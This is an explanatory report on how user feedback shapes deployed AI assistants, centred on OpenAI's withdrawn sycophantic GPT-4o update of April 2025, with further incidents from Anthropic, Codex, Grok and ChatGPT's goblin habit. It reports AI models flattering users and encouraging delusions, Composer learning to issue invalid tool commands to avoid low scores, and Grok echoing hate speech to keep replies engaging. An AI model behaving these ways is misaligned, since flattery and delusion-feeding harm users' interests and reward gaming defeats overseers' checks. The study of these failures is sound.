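# Does user feedback correct deployed AI models or make them drift?

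## Kinds of user feedback and what developers use them for

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT constantly collect their users' reactions. This feedback may help correct the models, because users notice when a new version behaves badly and the company fixes it. It may also cause the models to drift, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and a company that follows approval will build models that agree with users more.

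User feedback here means anything users do that a developer records as a judgement of the model, such as clicking a thumbs-up, sending an angry message or coming back the next day. Its effect depends on which of these signals the developer collects and how the developer uses them.

### How developers update an assistant

An assistant runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict how text continues. This first stage, pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves towards users, such as when it refuses a request and how readily it contradicts someone. Developers usually update a running product with a new round of post-training.

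OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a flattering version of its GPT-4o model, outlines ChatGPT's training cycle. Engineers first train the model to imitate a broad set of good answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, reward signals score the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight engineers give each one shapes the model's behaviour.

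People cannot score every answer by hand during training, so developers use a second model, called a reward model, to predict what a human judge would prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and train the reward model on them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Any habit of the judges, good or bad, can pass into the reward model's predictions and from there into the assistant.

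Developers then evaluate the candidate version. OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, ran safety tests, and had experienced staff chat with the model to see whether anything felt wrong. If the candidate did well, the company ran an A/B test, which randomly gives a small share of users the new version while others keep the current one. It compared the two groups on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It then released the new version to everyone and monitored it, with the option of a rollback to an earlier version.

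The pace of this cycle varies widely. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a much faster cycle at Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools. Cursor turned users' reactions to the coding model Composer into reward signals, retrained the model, ran automated tests and shipped a new version as often as every five hours. At that speed, a bad version can be replaced quickly, but people have very little time to examine what changed.

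### The kinds of feedback

| Kind | Who gives it | How soon | What it cannot register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings | The minority of users who choose to click | Seconds or minutes after an answer | The reason for the click; whether the advice later turned out badly |
| Side-by-side choices | Users to whom the product shows two answers | During the conversation | A fault that both answers share |
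| Engagement metrics | Every user, with no extra effort | From minutes to a month | Whether the use did the person any good |
| Written complaints | Users willing to explain themselves | In the next message, or later through a form | Faults that users do not notice, or enjoy |
| Public outcry | Users who post in public, then journalists | Days | Slow, mild or private harms |

Thumbs ratings are easy to collect and plentiful, but they come from a small and unusual share of conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users gave a "love" reaction, a heart that works much like a thumbs-up, to about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. The people who rate are mostly very satisfied or very dissatisfied, so a plain average of their ratings can miss a system's true quality by 40 to 50 percentage points, according to *Correcting Selection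 Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026).

Ratings also depend on when users click. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study of Meta's social chat characters, found that users often gave no thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question, but gave one to the concrete answer that came later. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups from such data learns to favour pleasantries, and to prefer wordy answers to useful questions. Han and colleagues found that their reward model also marked down appropriate refusals, because users rarely send a heart after a chatbot declines a request.

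Users also can't easily take a rating back. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and examined the interface they were using, which offered no way to change feedback after sending it. Someone who gave a piece of advice a thumbs-up and regretted following it a month later could not change the rating. The researchers note that their sample was young, mostly male and not representative, but this limitation was part of the interface and so applied to all users.

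Side-by-side choices avoid part of the selection problem because the product decides when to ask. But they only rank the two answers, so they don't reveal when both flatter the user. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that some products use these choices in training while others use them only to compare models, and a user looking at the two answers can't tell which.

Engagement metrics cover all users, including the great majority who never rate anything. Meta's shortest-term metric recorded whether a user sent another message within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues used two broader measures for Meta's week-long A/B tests. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the test window in which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Depth can therefore rise if a new version drives away the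 lightest users, even though nobody is using the product more.

Usage is harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, but also that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Both can be reasonable. But a person may return because yesterday's answer solved a problem, because it failed to, or because the assistant has become a comfort that is hard to give up, and the return rate doesn't distinguish these cases. Engagement is also a poor check on ratings. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, so a developer who uses engagement to confirm ratings may be measuring the same liking twice.

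Written feedback is rarer than thumbs ratings but much more informative. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 76% of respondents had given a thumbs rating and 29% had written a comment. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the system's performance or report a fault, and social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Many complaints never reach a feedback form because users just tell the chatbot that it is wrong. Developers need to sort these corrections before acting on them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to sort negative feedback from real conversations and judged that only 47.9% of it should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest was personal, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and then wanted it vegan.

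Public outcry consists of complaints that users make outside the product. About four in five of the people Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed did not report sharing feedback elsewhere, and those who did mainly used X, then Facebook and Reddit. It takes a conspicuous fault to cause an outcry, as the flattering GPT-4o version did. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* collected posts from exasperated users ("Oh God, please stop this"), and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) heard from several journalists within days. Outcry can push a company to act when its own figures look fine, but a version that flattered people a little more subtly might have caused none.

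### Detecting faults, deciding on a release, training

Developers put all this material to three uses, and the distinction between them matters more than the distinction between kinds of feedback.

Developers use feedback to find faults, which somebody then investigates. There is good evidence that users supply information that automated checks lack. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in answers from a strong model, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked two other models to improve the faulty answers, with and without a simulated user's complaint. The larger model repaired 86.3% of the errors without the complaint and 95.6% with it, while the smaller model's repair rate rose from 42.7% to 77.9%. With feedback from real conversations, the rate rose from 70% to 89% for the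 larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. The figures for real conversations are rougher, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automated scoring of these cases.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also asked an AI judge to compare the revisions. In the real cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. A developer who relied on AI judges alone would have discarded many of the repairs that users had made possible.

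Developers use feedback to choose which existing version of a model to release. They usually run an A/B test, but they can use a prediction of user feedback instead. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict love reactions and compared its scores with live results for ten versions of Meta's chatbot. Because the correlation was 0.95, they proposed blocking any version whose score fell. They also warned against using the score alone, since it mainly captures a positive tone.

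In training, feedback becomes part of the reward signal and changes the model itself, to varying degrees. A developer can reward the model directly for predicted approval or, more cautiously, use the prediction to help pick which sample answers the next version should imitate, as Nie and colleagues ended up doing.

For example, suppose a user tells an assistant that she wants to leave her job and open a café in a village of 900 people, and that it will break even at 300 customers a day. The assistant calls the plan inspiring and suggests names for the café. She clicks thumbs-up, although the response doesn't mention that 300 customers a day is equal to a third of the village's population.

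If the company uses ratings only to find faults, her thumbs-up has little effect. Staff looking for problems would probably start with the thumbs-down ratings, so they would not read her conversation or find the fault. If someone did open it, the missing arithmetic would be obvious despite her thumbs-up.

Suppose instead that the company is running an A/B test between this flattering version and a blunter one that mentions the 900 inhabitants. The company now counts her click along with those of other users. If enough of them react as she did, it releases the flattering version to everyone, which changes the assistant people use without changing either model.

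In training, the click raises the score of answers like the one she received. The next version becomes somewhat more likely to praise a plan without doing the sums, perhaps for other users and in subjects unrelated to cafés. Users then rate that version's answers in the next round.

If a user clicked thumbs-down because a model's blunt answer annoyed her, a reviewer could read the exchange and dismiss the complaint. But the click still counts in a total or a reward signal unless someone has built in a correction.

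Developers often use the same click for several purposes. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that when a user gives its Claude assistant a thumbs rating, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may use it to analyse how well the service works, conduct research and train models. OpenAI has used thumbs data both as a reward signal and as a measure in A/B tests. Once a model has been trained to earn thumbs-ups, a good thumbs-up rate in an A/B test is weak evidence that the model is good, because the test measures the same thing that training rewarded.

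### Sycophancy, drift and what counts as correction

The café answer is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* used the shorter description "overly flattering or agreeable", and the company's later account added validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Praise for a sound plan is not sycophancy, because it is accurate and does not come at the user's expense.

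Drift is a change in behaviour over successive versions, away from what the developer says it intends. It need not involve flattery, and each step may be too small for anyone to object to. Reward hacking means raising the reward signal without serving the purpose it stands for. Jackson and colleagues give an example from Composer, a model they trained with a process that discarded every case in which it issued an invalid command to one of its software tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the low scores. Sycophancy can also be reward hacking, when the signal is approval and its purpose is to find helpful answers.

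Jackson and colleagues are not very worried about reward hacking, because they think real users are hard to fool and each hack works as a bug report. They argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, "climbing it, by definition, leads to a better model". The argument depends on that condition. A developer who defines better behaviour as behaviour that gets better feedback has ruled out drift by definition, so no rating could reveal it.

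Correction therefore needs a stricter definition. Feedback corrects a model when the model's behaviour moves towards a standard that someone set independently of that feedback. For the café, the standard could be simple arithmetic. For tone and candour it has to be written down, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, is an obvious candidate. However, the Spec is only partly independent of feedback. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company treats a mismatch between behaviour and the Spec caused by training as a "serious bug" and resolves it by adjusting one or the other. The company also draws on public feedback and what it learns about user preferences when it revises the text. This is sensible because a written rule can be wrong, but it means that a fair test of correction has to use the standard as it stood before the feedback arrived.

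A standard can also loosen in practice while its wording stays the same. In her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organization comes to accept repeated departures from its own standard. Each departure that passes without visible harm makes the next one easier to accept.

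## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. User feedback helped both cause and end the problem. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous.

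### From test version to rollback

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. For the April update, engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes, hoping to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They chose the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests and A/B tested them on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

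Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that when OpenAI started tracking usage closely in early 2023, some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway, starting the rollout on 24 April and finishing on 25 April.

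Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), OpenAI shared no new benchmark results because it considered the improvements hard to quantify.

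Users began complaining right away. VentureBeat (2025) described a Reddit post in which ChatGPT said a plan to sell "shit on a stick" was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. When another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, the model praised the user's clarity and self-trust.

On Sunday 27 April, as Live Science reported, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". His wording also covered the late March version, which OpenAI was about to restore. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Willison (2025) published the old and new prompts in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* after a hacker extracted them. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be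 direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Engineers could make this change quickly because it didn't require changing the model itself.

On Monday 28 April OpenAI began a full rollback to the March version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Meanwhile, the teams behind ChatGPT gathered at short notice in San Francisco to work out what had gone wrong. According to Fortune, Altman announced on Tuesday that all free users were back on the earlier version and that paying users should follow later that day.

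### OpenAI's explanation of the cause

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better memory of a user's earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had tested changes like these one at a time, and each had looked beneficial. But it believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

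OpenAI has not published how it combines reward signals, but a simple weighted average shows how one signal can lose influence even if nobody changes it. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a candid answer about the village café 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.77 overall and the flattering one 0.63. At 40%, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training rewards flattery even though the primary signal's scores are the same.

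OpenAI called this explanation an "early assessment". It wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

Engineers would normally establish the cause with an ablation, retraining the model without one of the changes and comparing the results, but OpenAI published none. Its earlier tests of the separate changes can't replace one, because the release process had no test for sycophancy, so a change could have made the model more flattering and still looked beneficial. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite account, reporting that teams examined what went into HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Those teams may have run experiments that OpenAI did not publish.

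It is also unclear how new this pressure was. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) wrote in a Wall Street Journal report, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, that a shift towards one-click user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. In passages of that report quoted by the blogger ziyunli, people involved in the training described a method called LUPO ("local user preference optimization"), which used side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Because GPT-4o was so popular, engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. If this is right, the thumbs signal strengthened an existing pressure towards responses that users liked.

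Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests a more specific mechanism. He thinks OpenAI probably trained a reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then optimized GPT-4o against it too hard, so predicted approval kept rising while the answers got worse. This fits OpenAI's description, but he inferred it from a few sentences.

Two other explanations circulated. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, first blamed a system message with "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI later said that the prompt's instruction to match the user's vibe was not the cause, and Willison noted reports that it had been there for much longer. An old instruction can't by itself explain a sudden change, though it may have made the new model's flattery worse. The software engineer Goedecke cited a post by Mikhail Parakhin, an industry insider, who traced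 the flattery to the memory feature. According to Parakhin, users who saw candid profiles of themselves ("Has narcissistic tendencies") were so offended that developers hid the profiles and trained the model to flatter. This account, which is one person's recollection, also traces the flattery to users' dislike of criticism.

OpenAI's embarrassing admissions are the most believable part of its account. The company had little reason to invent a missing test or an ignored warning, and employees separately told the Times about the A/B result and the testers' objection. Its explanation of the cause is weaker evidence because only OpenAI has the data. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) observed three months later that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. One company's account of one failure also cannot show how often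 user feedback misleads developers, since the public may never learn about a bad version that an A/B test stops. Outsiders may eventually learn more, because 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

### Why the checks did not stop the release

Before OpenAI trained HH, its Model Spec already said that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". The update therefore drifted from a standard that did not depend on the ratings. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said it was concerning that the company had deployed a model with goals so different from the ones it wanted.

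The results of the automated tests, which OpenAI calls offline evaluations, were generally good. These tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and OpenAI used them as a proxy for how useful the model would be. It later concluded that they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users trying to do direct harm and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide, so a model that praised a well-meaning user's bad business plan would pass them.

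No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring a user's tone and emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of that process. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to public datasets that OpenAI could have used. A test might not have settled the matter, however. Adler asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* what such tests would have shown, and he warned Goldman that training a model not to flatter might only teach it not to flatter when the flattery would be obvious.

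OpenAI can act without an outcry when it does have a relevant measure. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

The expert testers came closest to catching the fault, but accounts of their warning differ. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was "slightly off", that they were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Perhaps the testers discussed it among themselves without recording it as a formal finding. But if the Times is right, OpenAI's leaders overruled a more specific warning than the company's post suggests.

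OpenAI then had to choose between good metrics and a few people's unease. It launched HH because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision. Lambert is fairly sympathetic to OpenAI, noting that AI researchers are trained to improve measurable scores, that models that feel odd are common, and that testers can easily persuade themselves that a vague impression is right or wrong.

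However, HH's good test results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train HH and to test it, and flattery can also make users return more often.

### Why test users liked what vocal users hated

User feedback had opposite effects at different stages. Thumbs ratings probably made the model too agreeable during training, and OpenAI then released it because of favourable A/B test results. Public complaints exposed the problem within two days of the full release. OpenAI was also monitoring usage and feedback inside the product that weekend, but it has not reported whether ratings fell, so the complaints may not have been the only feedback that revealed the problem.

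Users tiring of flattery over time can't alone explain why many people hated the update during its first weekend, when people in the A/B test had been coming back daily to the same model. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback", which implies that flattery pleases people at first and disappoints them later. This fits Goldman's experience. She enjoyed ChatGPT calling her ideas for an outline "absolutely pivotal" until she wondered whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. But if users only needed time to tire of flattery, the complaints should have come later, though OpenAI has not published how long the test lasted.

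The people who complained may not have been typical users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, said after the rollback that some users had appreciated the outgoing, emoji-rich personality. If one in 10,000 weekly users had complained publicly, that would have been 50,000 people. Even with that many complaints, most users could have liked HH or not noticed the change.

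Users also knew more after the release. In an A/B test, a person ChatGPT calls brilliant can't easily tell that it says the same to everyone, but once the update was public, people could compare screenshots. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that people detected sycophancy by noticing repeated superlatives, posing as someone else, or comparing versions of the model. These methods aren't very reliable. One user in the study remembered the April version as objective and thought the flattery began after May, by which time OpenAI had already withdrawn HH.

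Praise is also easier to see through when it is for somebody else's idea. People in the A/B test were judging praise of their own ideas, while people looking at screenshots were judging praise of other people's. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman's view that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Some of the best-known screenshots came from users who were deliberately provoking the model, such as one who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that it "has potential". These screenshots show that the model would praise almost anything, but not how often it misled people who were asking seriously.

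Finally, a good average in the A/B test may have hidden a serious fault. Lambert suggests that HH may have been a far better assistant for most interactions and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If satisfaction rose by 2 points in 95% of conversations and fell by 20 points in the other 5%, the average would still rise by 0.9 points, and the new version would win the test.

OpenAI could probably separate these explanations with data it already has, by checking whether the same users' ratings declined over time and whether the results differed by type of conversation. The published evidence counts against an explanation based only on time, but it can't show how much of the difference came from who complained, what they could compare, or how OpenAI averaged the results.

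### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI made many commitments in its two posts. The table lists the main ones, the weakness each addressed, and whether people outside the company could check the commitment.

| Promise | Weakness in April | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|
| Block launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B results look good | Good numbers outweighed the testers' doubts | Hardly, because a blocked launch may never become public |
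| Add sycophancy tests to the release process and test more of the Model Spec | No release test measured sycophancy | Only if OpenAI publishes the results |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Neither measured sycophancy in enough detail | Only if OpenAI publishes its methods |
| Give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction | Too much focus on short-term feedback | No |
| Let volunteers try some updates first, in an "alpha" phase | Little direct comment from users before launch | Yes, by taking part |
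| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Vague release notes | Yes, by reading the notes |
| Offer several default personalities | One default for 500 million people | Yes, in the product |

The first promise matters most, because in April OpenAI had a warning but no rule requiring the company to act on it. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz was astonished that OpenAI had no such rule already. He would go further and give the expert testers a veto. If they collectively felt something was wrong, OpenAI would have to persuade them otherwise before launching.

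Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward signal. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Emmett Shear, who was briefly the company's interim chief executive, argued that a model may exploit any reward signal, and that exploiting one that comes from users means manipulating them. OpenAI keeps the ratings because it thinks a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

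As a compromise, Mowshowitz proposes using thumbs ratings to assess models but not to train them. This would remove one cause of the April failure, but HH had also passed an assessment based on users' reactions. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that release tests generally favour versions that keep users coming back, even if nobody trains a model to do so. It argues that this pressure is weak so far, because each test only decides whether one update goes out. In April, however, OpenAI was choosing among several versions. If one of them had become more flattering for some other reason, the A/B test could still have led OpenAI to pick it.

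## Faults that users reported and faults they did not

Public complaints ended the April 2025 episode within days, and OpenAI's main argument for releasing models early relies on this kind of correction. Under its policy of "iterative deployment", the company releases more capable models in steps, watches how people use each one and applies what it learns to the next.

### The case for iterative deployment

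OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argues that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. After two years of giving outside developers access to its models, OpenAI found that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. It also credited users with making GPT-4 more accurate, because ChatGPT answers they had flagged as incorrect were a main source of data for that work. GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, but the two models differed in many other ways, so this figure doesn't show how much the flags contributed.

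The policy also depends on a view of how AI will progress. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected a sudden leap to world-changing systems, which would have made caution before release the only sensible approach. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out, though not its only safety strategy, and promised that "we will learn quickly and course-correct".

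Testers can only look for faults they have thought of, while hundreds of millions of users try things no tester would. This use exposes faults while models are still weak enough for the damage to be limited. The developer can then replace the software for everyone in about a day, whereas a car maker has to recall each car. Keeping a model in the laboratory longer would delay the discovery of many faults without removing them.

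OpenAI accepts some limits to this argument. It describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it may release some future systems only to trusted users. But even for today's chatbots, the argument holds only if somebody notices the fault and the company can undo it quickly. Other incidents from 2025 and 2026 make it possible to check both conditions.

### Faults that made the product worse

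In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had become worse or erratic. Engineers found three separate faults, all in the systems that run the models rather than in the models themselves. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the first fault sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. The second, a misconfiguration, corrupted the output of several models for between three days and just over a week. The third, a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a model's calculations for a particular chip, affected the smaller Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

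Anthropic admitted that its staff took too long to notice the faults, as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported. The decline began in early August. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that engineers had found the causes and put mitigations in place by 12 September, about five weeks later. Users had noticed the decline, but their reports were confusing because each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy.

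In spring 2026, users complained for a month about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, one of which was a response to earlier complaints that the Opus 4.6 model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because its tests showed only slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users then complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default. If Anthropic had looked only at how many users stayed on medium, it might have concluded that they were content.

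On 26 March engineers introduced a change that was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working, but without its reasoning for earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use missed the bug, partly because two unrelated internal experiments hid it. Engineers took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

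On 16 April Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final response. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They lifted the limits on 20 April.

Anthropic thanked the users who had sent or posted specific, reproducible examples, and credited them with making the fixes possible. This is good evidence for OpenAI's claim that real use reveals what tests miss. But Anthropic had been investigating since early March, and at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

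Complaints can also lead engineers to look for a large fault that may not exist. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team responded when users said its coding assistant had become worse around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. Employees' use and the main product metrics gave no immediate sign of a problem. The team moved all of OpenAI's staff to the setup customers used, made complaints traceable to the exact hardware involved, and began sorting more than 100 reports a day.

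An investigation of Codex found several small problems but no conclusive large one. Older hardware performed slightly worse. Quality fell when Codex repeatedly summarized a long conversation to save space. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence. Users also complained that Codex had become slower, although measured response times had improved. In a few of these cases, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, a real slowdown that the overall figures did not show.

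The team also trained models to predict hourly user retention, an engagement metric, from details such as hardware, software version and time of day. The results gave some support to the finding about older hardware. A fall in retention can help engineers find a fault, even if a rise is weak evidence that a model is good.

The quickest reversal was at xAI, whose chatbot Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update accidentally restored old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI wrote that the next morning it "observed undesired responses". The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

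xAI tested the instructions separately and found three that were responsible: not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to keep the reply engaging. As a result, Grok sometimes put engaging the user ahead of its core values, and it reinforced hate speech already in a thread. Engadget reports that xAI then removed the old code and published the new instructions.

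This fault resembles sycophancy, because Grok went along with whoever was talking to it. A user who wanted a hateful reply and got one had no reason to complain, but everyone else on X could also read the reply. In a private chat, the same behaviour might have lasted much longer.

### Faults that users enjoyed

A fault can last for months if users merely find it charming. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins in ChatGPT's answers asked colleagues to include them in the resulting investigation. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

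OpenAI staff traced the habit to its source only after GPT-5.4 was released. A reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had given higher scores to metaphors that mentioned creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, but the habit had also spread to other responses. OpenAI retired the personality and removed the signal. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so it had the habit too, and engineers had to suppress it with an instruction.

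Goblins do no harm, but the case shows two weaknesses in the argument for iterative deployment. First, a person who sees one goblin has nothing to report, because the fault is visible only to someone who counts goblins across many conversations. Second, a habit that has already entered the next model's training data is harder to remove than a released model, which a company can withdraw in a day.

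OpenAI learned of a far more serious fault from users who were praising ChatGPT. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with the chatbot and felt that it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails put the new behaviour "on our radar".

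The emails turned out to be an early sign that ChatGPT was encouraging delusions. It told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension. Some people were absorbed for a few hours, while others came back every day for weeks or months. Many of them would have looked like satisfied customers in thumbs ratings or retention figures.

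OpenAI did not see how widespread these conversations were because its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The rollback in April didn't solve the problem either, because the March version was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

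Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often such crises happen or what would have happened without the chatbot. Altman wrote that "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states" could have serious problems, but some mental health professionals thought OpenAI might be understating the risk.

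In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. That month it also released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. An update in October helped the model recognize distress, and the company began searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Psychiatrists at Stanford judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but found that it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users found the safer model colder and felt they had lost a friend, so their feedback weighed against the safety changes.

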